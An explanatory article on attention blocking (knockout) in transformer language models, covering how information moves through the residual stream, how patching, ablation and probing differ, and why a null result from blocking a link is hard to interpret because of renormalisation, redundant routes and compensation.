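# Blocking attention to locate information in transformers, and what a null result shows

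## How information moves through a transformer, and what it means to locate it

Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, is a method for finding out where information travels inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A researcher picks two words in a prompt, stops the network from passing anything directly from one to the other, and checks whether the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network does by its internal computations. If the output collapses, the researcher can fairly easily conclude that the network was using that connection. An unchanged output is much harder to interpret, partly because of how transformers work and partly because people speak loosely when they say that some piece of information "is" somewhere inside one.

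### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J), and predicts the next token. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the example prompt "Beats Music is owned by", for which the correct next word is "Apple". If we assume for simplicity that each word is one token, the prompt has five positions, and the model makes its prediction at the last one, "by".

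The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied. Every layer has an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron", a small ordinary neural network). Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

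Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention update and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the MLP update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Every sublayer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, but the stream itself computes nothing. Whatever layer 5 adds is still there in layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "by" into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

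The MLP sublayer processes each position separately. At the end of the name "Beats Music", for instance, Geva and colleagues found a component of GPT-2's layer-20 MLP update that favours tokens such as "Technologies", "Apple" and "iPod". That update changes only the vector at "Music".

The attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each position $i$, head $h$ gives every position $j$ a weight $A_{ij}$, depending on how well a vector computed at $i$ (the query) matches one computed at $j$ (the key). The weights for a given $i$ add up to one. The head then forms a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, after a linear transformation $W^h$:

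$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, x_j^{\ell-1} W^{\ell,h}$$

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. "Beats" can't attend to "Music", so the vector at "Music" is the first that can depend on the whole name.

The position that attends is the reader, the position it attends to is the source, and by→Music is the link through which "by" reads "Music". The arrow points against the flow of information, which takes some getting used to. (Papers don't agree on the words either. Geva and colleagues call the reading position the source.)

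### Only attention crosses positions

The weighted sum is the only operation above that mixes vectors from different positions. The embedding, the MLPs and the final conversion into logits each act on one position at a time. If every weight between different positions were zero, the prediction after "by" would depend only on the word "by" and its place in the sequence. The model would continue "Beats Music is owned by" and "This bridge was designed by" in the same way. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case, a transformer with no layers, which can learn only which tokens tend to follow a given token ("Obama" after "Barack").

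It follows that when GPT-2 answers "Apple", attention has carried some information about Beats Music to the last position. But the architecture doesn't determine which route the information took, or in which layers. It can move directly from "Music" to "by" in any of 48 layers. It can also move from "Music" to "is" or "owned" in one layer and then to "by" in a later one, which can happen in 2,256 ways, not counting different attention heads or longer routes. Most of these paths presumably carry nothing that matters, and finding the ones that do takes experiments.

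### What "the information is here" can mean

Suppose someone claims that the owner of Beats Music "is represented at the token 'Music' in layer 20". That statement contains at least four separate claims, each with its own test.

Saying that information is at a certain place in the model may mean that an observer can decode it from the vector there. The usual test is a linear probe. To test for a company's owner, the researcher collects the layer-20 vectors from many prompts of the form "X is owned by", labels each with the correct owner, fits a linear classifier to some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the vectors differ systematically with the owner, but a probe can also score well by memorising word identities. If "Beats" always goes with "Apple" in the training examples, the probe only needs to recognise the name. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning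 from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard precaution, a control task in which words receive random labels. If the probe learns the random labels just as easily, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

Locating information can also mean finding a vector that brings the behaviour back when restored. Activation patching tests this with three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In the clean run, the model processes "Beats Music is owned by" and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model gets a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "Xbox Live is owned by". In the patched run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but inserts the saved vector at one position and layer. If replacing the vector at "Live" with the one from "Music" changes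 the output from "Microsoft" to "Apple", then the "Music" vector was sufficient, given everything else the two prompts share. Because both prompts ask about an owner, the patch can't reveal where the model represents the question. Results also vary with the kind of corruption. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP activations in GPT-2 on factual prompts, the patching effect peaked two to five times as high when they corrupted the subject with random noise as when they replaced it with a similar subject.

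The depth of the patch also matters, because a vector from layer 20 already contains the results of all the clean computation below it. We learn nothing from patching "by" after the last layer, since the model computes its prediction from that vector and "Apple" will always come back.

In a third sense, information is located at a place in the network if removing it there damages the behaviour. In mean ablation, the researcher replaces the vector at "Music" with its average over many prompts of the same form. The average keeps what the prompts share, such as being in English and having a product name at this position, but loses which product it is. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider this slightly more principled than replacing the vector with zeros, because zero is not a special value for the network.

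Restoring information and removing it don't give mirror-image results, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. To answer "Apple", the model needs both the subject (Beats Music) and the relation (ownership, as opposed to, say, year of launch). This is an AND gate, so removing either one ruins the answer, but if a corrupted prompt has changed both, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back. If "Music" and "is" both carried the owner and "by" could take it from either, that would be an OR gate. Restoring either one would then be enough, but removing either one would do nothing, so a researcher who only removed things one at a time would conclude that neither position mattered.

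The last meaning is that information passes along a particular connection. Researchers test this with attention blocking, in which they set the weight of by→Music to zero in every head over a run of consecutive layers, called the layer window, and leave everything else alone. Geva and colleagues distinguish this from patching, which is used to find where information is located, while blocking is used to find where it propagates. Mean ablation at "Music" prevents any later computation from getting the product from the vector there, whereas blocking by→Music leaves that vector intact, so "is" and "owned" can still read it. The same model could therefore fail on a prompt under the ablation but still succeed on it under the block.

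Researchers also use two methods related to patching. Activation steering adds a direction to the residual stream, such as the average vector for Apple's products minus the average for Microsoft's, to test whether the output shifts toward Apple. An activation swap puts a vector from one normal run into another (for example, "Xbox Live" into "Beats Music"). Researchers compare the effect with that of swapping in a product with the same owner as Beats Music, to separate the effect of changing the owner from the disruption caused by inserting any foreign vector.

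### Decodable but unused

People often infer the other three claims from decoding. In one case from the running example, the architecture alone shows that this inference is wrong. A probe might well decode "Apple" from the vector at "Music" after the last layer, but no attention sublayer follows, so nothing in that vector can reach "by" or affect the answer. Vectors in earlier layers can also contain information that doesn't affect the answer. For example, attention may copy the owner from "Music" to "is" even though no later position reads it from "is". The vector at "Music" will also reflect plenty about the product, such as the fact that it streams songs, that isn't needed to identify the owner.

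Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. The network treats patches of the image as tokens and reads its answer off one extra token. In the final layers, probes on patches that contain a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations no longer changed the prediction. This is partly because few layers remain in which attention could carry information from those patches to the answer token. More surprisingly, probes did poorly in the middle layers, but copying one shape's activation from an image with two shapes into an image with one flipped the prediction from 1 to 2. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a location is irrelevant to the prediction.

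*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides newer but rougher evidence from a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study took a probe that reads truthfulness from the model and used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, to split the probe's direction into many small features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's True/False answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random features. The gap between the first two groups was smaller across five reruns with a smaller feature set, where the figures were about 10%, 6% and 1%. The order held, but it would overstate the result to say that the model ignores the features that matter mainly to the probe.

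The clearest comparison comes from small transformers with two layers and one head per layer, which Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained to close nested brackets correctly in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Probes could decode the nesting depth from the residual stream (a correlation of 0.67 on the harder tasks), but removing the directions the probes found didn't lower accuracy on those tasks. Blocking the single link from the closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. However, further interventions in the paper indicate that the depth and distance directions help steer attention to the right bracket, so the decoded information can't simply be called unused. A network this small also offers very few routes around a blocked link, unlike models with dozens of layers and many heads.

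Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found the same for stated confidence, the number or phrase a model uses to report how sure it is of an answer. They could decode the confidence even at positions where their interventions had no effect.

### Measuring an effect

All these interventions need a measure of how much the output changed, and two are common. The change rate is the share of trials in which the model's top-ranked token differs from that of the untouched run. The logit difference measures how strongly the model prefers its original choice. In the version that Kumaran and colleagues use, it is the logit of the originally chosen token $y^*$ minus the mean logit of the $K-1$ alternatives:

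$$\Delta = z_{y^*} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq y^*} z_k$$

To see how the logit difference and the change rate differ, suppose the logits are 14 for "Apple", 11 for "Microsoft", 10 for "Google" and 9 for "Sony". The alternatives average 10, so the logit difference is 4. If an intervention lowers the "Apple" logit to 12, the logit difference halves, but the change rate is unaffected because "Apple" is still the top prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against relying on all-or-nothing measures for this reason, particularly when many components each contribute a little. Probabilities have a different problem, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. For patching, researchers often convert a measure into recovery, the share of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run that the patch closes.

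These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison, because almost any interference with a network disturbs it a little. Researchers therefore apply the same operation somewhere it shouldn't matter, as Sharma and colleagues did with their random links. A result is null when the measured effect can't be distinguished from the effect of such a control. The measured effect need not be zero, and it may include a small real effect.

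Suppose we block by→Music in layers 20 to 30 of GPT-2, and "Apple" remains the top prediction by as wide a margin as in the control. Some information about Beats Music still reached the last position, and only attention could have moved it there. What does the experiment show about the by→Music link?

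## Attention blocking and what a positive result shows

If the probability of "Apple" had collapsed instead, we could have concluded, roughly correctly, that GPT-2 was using the by→Music link in those layers. But a block does more to an attention head than remove one link, which affects how we should interpret a drop in performance.

### The intervention step by step

In each head, the reader at position $i$ computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every position $j$, namely the dot product of its query with the key at $j$, divided by a constant. The softmax turns these scores into weights:

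$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}+M_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}+M_{ik}}}$$

Here $M$ is the causal mask. $M_{ij}$ is 0 if position $i$ may attend to position $j$, and $-\infty$ if $j$ comes after $i$, which makes the attention weight zero. Attention blocking also sets $M_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ for a chosen pair of positions that the causal mask allows.

To block by→Music in layers 20 to 30, we run the prompt normally through layer 19. In each layer from 20 to 30, we then set the mask entry for "by" attending to "Music" to $-\infty$ in every head, before the softmax. From layer 31 on, "by" can attend to "Music" again. Since "by" is the last token, no other position attends to it, so the vectors at all other positions stay the same. Blocking is→Music could change the vectors at later positions, because they may attend to "is" after its vector has been altered.

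Suppose one head gives a score of 2 to "Music", 1 to "owned" and 0 to "by" itself, ignoring the other two tokens. The weights are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Blocking attention to "Music" sets its score to $-\infty$, and the weights become 0, 0.731 and 0.269. The weights on "owned" and "by" are about three times as large as before because the weights must still add up to one. In general, blocking a source with weight $A$ multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-A)$.

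### What renormalisation does to the result

We can work out exactly how much a block changes a head's output. Let $v$ be what the head reads from the source, and let $r$ be the weighted average of what it reads from everything else. The normal output is $Av + (1-A)r$ and the output after the block is $r$, so the change is

$$r - \left[Av + (1-A)r\right] = A\,(r - v)$$

Blocking a source with a large attention weight can have little effect if the source contributes roughly what the other tokens do. Blocking can also have a large effect when the source carries no information about the answer, if its weight is large and its contribution is unlike those of the other tokens.

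If we had set the weight to zero after the softmax and left the other weights alone, the change would have been $-Av$ instead. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares these two operations. Rescaling the remaining weights disturbs the output less when the removed and retained tokens have similar averages, but it can disturb the output more in other cases. Geva and colleagues say that a related method, zeroing the source's value vector (the $v$ above), has the same blocking effect. It cuts the same link, but it doesn't strengthen the others.

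If "Apple" disappears after the block, the last position may be missing something it needed from "Music", or it may be getting too much from the other positions. People mean only the first when they say that information travels along a link, but the drop in probability doesn't show which one happened.

### The original experiments

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout in 2023 to study how models recall facts. They took prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of simple statements about subjects and their attributes, and kept only those that the model completed correctly. This left 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and 1,199 for GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). They blocked the last position from attending to the subject tokens, the other tokens (which express the relation, such as "is owned"), or itself, within a window of 9 layers in GPT-2 and 5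 in GPT-J. They moved this window through the network and recorded the relative change in the probability of the original answer.

Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60%, which would take it from 0.50 to 0.20, for example. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by at most 35 to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. This order held whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt. Geva and colleagues conclude that the last position takes in the relation first and then uses it to query the subject.

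The peaks are better evidence than the percentages. If blocking the subject tokens merely disturbed the model, we would have no particular reason to expect the damage to concentrate in one range of layers, unless heads in those layers put more weight on the subject. In a follow-up test that narrowed the source down further, the researchers blocked every subject token except one. The prediction usually survived when the last subject token remained readable, but its probability typically fell by 50 to 100% when that token was blocked. We would expect this from the causal mask.

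In another of their checks, blocking the first position of the prompt hurt the prediction substantially, whatever token was there. But that position seems to supply none of the answer. When the last position could read only the first one, no attention update in either model had the right answer as its top token for any noticeable share of prompts.

The likely explanation is the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to put a lot of weight on the first token regardless of its meaning. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's treatment of the position signal, and the structure of the keys. None of these depends much on which word comes first. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) suggests that models use the sink to keep tokens from mixing too much. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight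 on the first token, blocking that token multiplies every other weight by ten.

Moving a sink's attention elsewhere can itself change a model's output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) spread the sinks' weight over the remaining image tokens in two models that process images and text. Accuracy stayed flat, but the output changed more than when the study removed the sinks.

Geva and colleagues reran their main experiment with the first position left open. Both peaks remained, but the largest drop for subject tokens shrank from 60% to 40%. For the other tokens in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the steady drop went from about 20% to less than 5%. Not all of the difference is an artefact, because many prompts begin with the subject, and in those prompts the open first position leaves part of the name readable. Still, 40% is probably the safer figure.

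### From a link to a mechanism, and what later work changed

Blocking can show that the prediction depends on attention from the last position to "Music", but not what information that attention carries. To investigate this, Geva and colleagues converted each attention update at the last position into scores over the vocabulary. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the top-scoring token in at least one layer was the answer the model went on to give. This fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject tokens. They also cancelled ten consecutive early MLP updates at the last subject token, which cut the share of subject-related words among the top tokens for that position's vector by about 88%. Cancelling attention updates there cut the share by less than 30%.

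They inferred from these results that early MLPs first add many associated facts to the vector at the end of the subject, that the relation then reaches the last position, and that attention heads finally extract the one fact that answers the question.

The part of this account that rests on blocking has held up fairly well. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the test with a narrower definition of the relation tokens and found large drops in layers 10 to 20 for both English and non-English prompts. It gives the same range for subject and relation, so it is better evidence for where the transfer happens than for the order. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that the subject matters most to the last position in the later layers of all three model families it tested. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applied the method to Mamba-1 and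 Mamba-2, which replace ordinary attention with a recurrent state, and also found a notable drop in the later-middle layers.

Researchers have had to revise the steps that rest on evidence other than blocking. In the multilingual models, both MLPs and attention heads extract the answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more at the last subject token than the MLPs do. The blocking results therefore don't establish where a model stores its facts.

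### Choosing layers, heads and links

A researcher blocking attention must choose how many layers, which heads and which tokens to include. Blocking more of them makes an effect more likely to appear but locates the information less precisely.

Blocking attention over a wider window of layers has a larger effect. Geva and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 21 layers, and the drops grew with the width while the two peaks remained. However, blocking the relation tokens in a single layer of GPT-2 had no significant effect, and Geva and colleagues suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers. They used wide windows mainly because these make it harder for information to cross in layers just outside the block. But an effect in a nine-layer window could come from any of the nine layers. Neighbouring windows also overlap, so a smooth curve over 40 windows contains far fewer than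 40 independent measurements. *Paths Not Taken* uses six layers, about a fifth of its model's depth, and Geva and colleagues chose widths that are nearly the same fraction.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) varies all three choices in one model, Laya, a 28-layer network that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a description of what it covers. A marker token precedes each option, and the network computes the option's score at that token. Laya has no causal mask, so a marker can read the words after it. To test whether the model follows names or descriptions, the researchers moved every name to another option's description, so that a correct answer requires following the description. Their fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name instead on 66.9% of 320 questions, an error they call the name shortcut.

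Blocking each marker from reading its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 lowered the shortcut rate to 16.2%. Blocking one layer at a time had the largest effect in layer 16, at 41.2 points. That layer therefore accounts for much of the effect, but blocking any single layer had less effect than blocking all four together.

Choosing heads raises a similar problem. Blocking a link in every head tests whether any of them uses it, whereas blocking it in a few heads tests only whether those few matter, since the rest can still attend to the same source. In Laya, the effect is spread across many heads. Khan and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 448 heads, one at a time, with its average, and this changed the shortcut rate by at most 8.8 points. They also found that one can't pick the right heads from their attention weights. The weight that markers put on names tracked the effect of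 blocking across windows of layers (a rank correlation of 0.73), but across individual heads its correlation with the effect of removing the head was 0.01.

Blocking attention to a whole group of tokens is a sensitive test, but it doesn't show which token matters. In the original experiments, the "relation" included every token that wasn't part of the subject or the last position, so a drop for that group might come from "owned", from a comma, or from the first-position effect. Geva and colleagues narrowed the source down to one token by testing the subject tokens separately.

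### Controls

The better 2026 studies block other links in the same layers as controls. Khan and colleagues mention ten link types but tabulate results for eight. In the table below, the first two rows are for layers 14 to 17, and the other six give the largest change they found in any four-layer window.

| Blocked link (reader→source) | Change in shortcut rate, in points | Layers |
|---|---|---|
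| marker→own name | −50.7 | 14–17 |
| marker→own description | +19.3 | 14–17 |
| marker→text | −1.6 | 10–13 |
| marker→question | −2.8 | 10–13 |
| marker→other options | +5.9 | 18–21 |
| name→own description | +5.0 | 14–17 |
| description→own name | +2.5 | 12–15 |
| option tokens→other options | +5.6 | 12–15 |

The six controls stay within 5.9 points of the baseline, about the width of its confidence interval. A drop of 50.7 points is very hard to attribute to general disturbance when comparable blocks do so little. The second row shows that the model follows names even more often without the descriptions, so the markers take information from both names and descriptions, and the two compete. A link can therefore strongly affect the output by working against the behaviour under study.

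However, these controls leave results roughly unchanged only when they cover a narrow window of layers. When Khan and colleagues blocked option tokens from attending to other options in all 28 layers, the shortcut rate rose to about 76%, and accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 90.3% to 86.6%. A block that covers many layers should therefore be compared with a control that covers just as many.

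Trying many windows and reporting the best one overstates its effect, so they also chose components on two sets of options and tested them on two others, where the shortcut rate still fell from 75.0% to 19.4%. They had written down their predictions beforehand, and 9 of the 12 turned out wrong, which is some reassurance that the method can produce results its users don't expect. For instance, they had expected markers to read the names in the first third of the network, but blocking those links in layers 0 to 7 changed the shortcut rate by at most 0.6 points.

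Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, blocked attention in only two or three heads per model. They asked the models questions such as who should speak about the Holi festival: the Indian person, the Cambodian person, or either. They then replaced the Indian person with someone else who has no connection to Holi and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between "either" and picking a person. They call this shift binding strength. Blocking the link from the related identity to the cultural item ("Indian"→"Holi") in the chosen heads lowered binding strength by 9 to 23% in eight models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of four architectures.

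The first control blocked the link from the unrelated identity ("Cambodian"→"Holi") in the same heads. In the four instruction-tuned models, binding strength rose by a small but statistically significant 5 to 6%. In the base models, only one such rise was significant. The second control blocked the original link in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, 100 times for each instruction-tuned model. The average change was between −0.2% and +0.2%, and none of the 400 trials matched the effect of the selected heads.

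This is good evidence that the heads matter, but the controls are less strict than they look. Floro and Benedetto selected the heads because their attention from identities to items distinguished related pairs from unrelated ones, and they acknowledge that this makes the test partly circular. The selected heads presumably put more weight on "Indian"→"Holi" than random heads do, and perhaps more than they put on "Cambodian"→"Holi". By the formula above, blocking a link with more attention weight has a larger effect, whatever information the link carries. A stricter control would block an unrelated link with the same attention weight. It would also help to know why blocking the unrelated link has a reliable effect in the opposite direction, which might come from renormalisation or from removing a competing signal.

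Blocking experiments also need to control for position, because tokens near the end of a prompt may matter simply because of where they are. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models given an image and a text with conflicting answers, and an instruction about which one to use. Blocking the instruction tokens from attending to the image or text strongly reduced compliance. To rule out position, they compared the words that name the source to use with nearby words about the output format, such as a request to answer in one word. Blocking the format words from attending to the image or text had a minimal effect.

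### What a positive result licenses

If a block lowers performance much more than matched controls do, we can conclude that the model used this link somewhere in these layers on these inputs. Strictly, "used" means only that the output depended on the reader having access to the source, given that the rest of the network ran as it did.

A positive result doesn't identify what passed over the link, because a block removes both the source's content and the head's processing of it. Geva and colleagues examined the subject vector in cases where attention extracted the answer. On average, the answer came about 1,000th in the vector's ranking of vocabulary tokens. The heads promoted it to first place, often using associations stored in their own parameters. So "by" may not simply copy the word "Apple" from "Music". A positive result also doesn't show that the source computed the content, since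 the source may have read it from an earlier token.

A positive result doesn't rule out other routes, including the same link in other layers. Khan and colleagues show this by deleting all the descriptions, so that names are the only evidence about the options. Their model then answered 83.8% of the questions correctly. Blocking marker→own name in layers 14 to 17, which had removed most of the shortcut, still left 61.5% correct. Accuracy fell to 12.7% only when they blocked the link in all layers. Layers 14 to 17 determine whether the model follows the name or the description when it has both, but much of the information about the name still gets through other layers when there are no descriptions.

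For similar reasons, the size of a drop doesn't measure the share of information the link carries. The 60% for subjects and the 35 to 45% for relations aren't shares of one total, because the answer needs both the subject and the relation. Floro and Benedetto regard their 9 to 23% as a lower bound on the heads' involvement, since later layers may make up for part of the loss. Renormalisation can instead inflate a measured effect.

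Finally, the result may not carry over to other prompts, even ones that ask for the same fact. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) put a short passage containing the answer before each question and blocked the last position from reading the subject in the question. The probability of the answer fell by less than 5% in both Llama-2 and Phi-2. Blocking the answer word in the passage lowered it by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) found a sharper contrast in Qwen2.5-1.5B with facts stated in the prompt. Blocking the stated attribute in layers 23 to 27 removed 59% of the benefit of including the fact, while blocking the subject removed none of it in any window of layers.

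## The argument from "no effect" to "not routed here"

Suppose that when we block by→Music in layers 20 to 30, GPT-2 still predicts "Apple" by as wide a margin as it does under a control block. GPT-2 may not carry the product's identity over that link in those layers, but the null result alone doesn't establish this. The conclusion also requires assumptions that are stronger than they look.

### Five claims that can't all be true

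A block is bound to cause a measurable loss if all of the following hold:

- The model needs information from the source to produce the output.
- The block closed every route by which that information could reach the reader.
- Nothing else in the network compensated.
- The score could register the loss.
- The sample was large enough to distinguish the loss from the effect of a control.

A null result therefore means that at least one of these claims is false, but it doesn't show which one. Whether researchers conclude that the reader didn't need the information or that the information took another route, they have to defend the other four claims.

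Kumaran and colleagues draw both conclusions in the same paper. The model states its confidence after the last token of the prompt, and they blocked that token from reading the question and the answer. The effect was no larger than in the control, so they concluded that the model doesn't compute its confidence from the question and answer at that point. In their longer prompt, blocking the same token from reading the newline right after the answer also had no effect, but this time they suggested that the information had travelled through the tokens in between.

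In the Beats Music case, we know that the model's answer depends on the product's identity, because the answer is different for Xbox Live. If nothing compensated for the block and the measurement was good enough, the identity must have reached "by" in other layers or through another token. But it may have travelled over the blocked link as well. To get from "no effect" to "not routed here", we also have to assume that the model doesn't send the same information over two routes at once.

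We can check which claim has failed. If the model doesn't need the source, perhaps because the answer is available elsewhere in the prompt, then changing the source makes no difference, and "Xbox Live" would get the same answer as "Beats Music". If a second route is open, blocks that are harmless one at a time do damage together. If other components compensated for the block, they behave differently in the blocked run than in the untouched one. If the score is too coarse, a finer one changes when it does not. If the sample is too small, the confidence interval is wide enough to include effects that matter.

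A positive control, an intervention that should have an effect, helps with both the score and the sample. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) studied sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", where replacing "successful" with "available" changes who "he" refers to. They swapped internal vectors between the two versions in ALBERT, a language model that fills in masked words, and measured how far ALBERT's preference between Paul and George shifted. Early in the network, swapping the vector at the changed word switched the prediction. When the two versions differed only by a synonym ("accessible" and "available"), no swap had a significant effect. This null result is fairly convincing because the same kind of swap, measured with the same score, had a large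 effect when the meaning changed.

### Two routes to the same output

When two routes are redundant, blocking either one alone can have no effect. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts of information that reach the reader over two routes, and let the output be $\min(1, a+b)$, which caps it at 1. If $a = b = 1$, blocking either route alone leaves the output at $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, but blocking both reduces it to 0. Testing each route separately would therefore miss both, however many prompts we used.

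If the output is simply $a + b$, with 0.5 arriving over each route, every single block halves it.

A second route hides the first only if the two have capacity to spare. In the capped example, setting $a = b = 0.5$ leaves none, so blocking either route alone has a visible effect again. Routes can also be partly hidden. If each carries 0.7, blocking one causes a drop of 0.3 and blocking both causes a drop of 1, so the two single effects add up to only 0.6. Each route then looks less than half as strong as it is, and a small sample might not reveal its effect.

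We can also start from a corrupted run where neither route carries anything, and restore one route. The table compares this with blocking, and also covers a case where the output needs both routes.

| Output | Both open | One blocked | Both blocked | One restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a+b)$, each route carries 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a+b$, each route carries 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $a \times b$, each route carries 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

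The capped output behaves like the OR gate in the Beats Music example, and the product behaves like the AND gate. Restoring therefore finds redundant routes that blocking one route at a time misses, and blocking finds routes that restoring one at a time would miss.

### Removing and restoring in practice

The two methods can therefore give different maps of the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If we replace both words with random ones and restore one component at a time, we find only the neuron. If we remove components instead, we find the head, the neuron and both words.

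People often summarise this by saying that removing a component tests whether it is necessary and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models (models that score the outputs of other models), labels its patching modes this way. The summary is fine if "necessary" is taken to mean necessary while everything else is intact, since a component can fail that test and still contribute half of the effect.

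For attention links, the counterpart of restoring is to block a whole group and reopen one member. Geva and colleagues did this by letting the last position read only one of the subject tokens. They found that the last subject token was usually enough, and this would have been true even if other tokens had carried a copy of the same information.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the asymmetry to classify a network's connections. They search the network twice, once by removing connections from a clean run and once by restoring them in a corrupted run. They assign a connection to an AND gate if they find it only by removal, and to an OR gate if they find it only by restoration. If they find it both ways, they treat its contribution as additive. They tested the labels in GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the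 store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, whereas removing two additive connections did significantly more.

The OR result is partly built into the labelling, because a connection is only labelled OR if removal has missed it. The AND result is more informative, because the labelling doesn't guarantee that a second removal adds so little. Chen and colleagues also found that OR gates almost always connect components with the same function, as we would expect if the routes are interchangeable. But it isn't clear how common OR gates are, since one search method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive connections, while another found mostly additive ones.

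Redundancy can also make a search's result depend on the order in which it tests connections. Many methods test connections one at a time and leave out each one that can be removed without harm. When two connections are redundant, the search removes whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for decades. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies one of their standard examples to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. The bottle would have shattered even if one of them hadn't thrown. This is overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each enough on its own. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown.

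None of the interventions in the table can distinguish the two cases. In both, stopping one child leaves the bottle broken, stopping both saves it, and one throw is enough to break it. The cases differ in what Billy's rock actually did. In a network, we can investigate this by comparing the second route in the untouched run and in the blocked run. Under overdetermination, the second route carried the information all along, so the block never closed every route. Under preemption, the second route takes over only after the block, so the network compensated. The known examples of preemption in language models are attention heads that compensate when researchers remove other heads.

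Mueller writes that simple removal finds the preempting cause (Suzy's throw) and misses only the backup. This holds if the backup is less effective than the original, but not if the backup is perfect, because then the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws.

Overdetermination may arise in a network when two neurons feed a third whose response levels off. Either neuron alone would drive the third almost to its maximum, so removing one has little effect. The two neurons needn't have the same function. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. They look interchangeable if every prompt contains both kinds of term, but a more varied set of prompts would show that they respond to different terms.

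Mueller discusses how a null result can also mislead without a second route. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, an attention link might carry a signal that raises "Apple" and also activates a component that lowers it by the same amount. Blocking the link would remove both effects and leave the output unchanged.

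Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, which makes each of them detectable. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found don't settle whether it occurs there, because they were found in GPT-2 small, which is a small model. Researchers also first described backup heads on the same task, so some of these gates may be cases of preemption. However, researchers have often removed large parts of trained networks without much loss in performance, which suggests plenty of redundancy of some kind.

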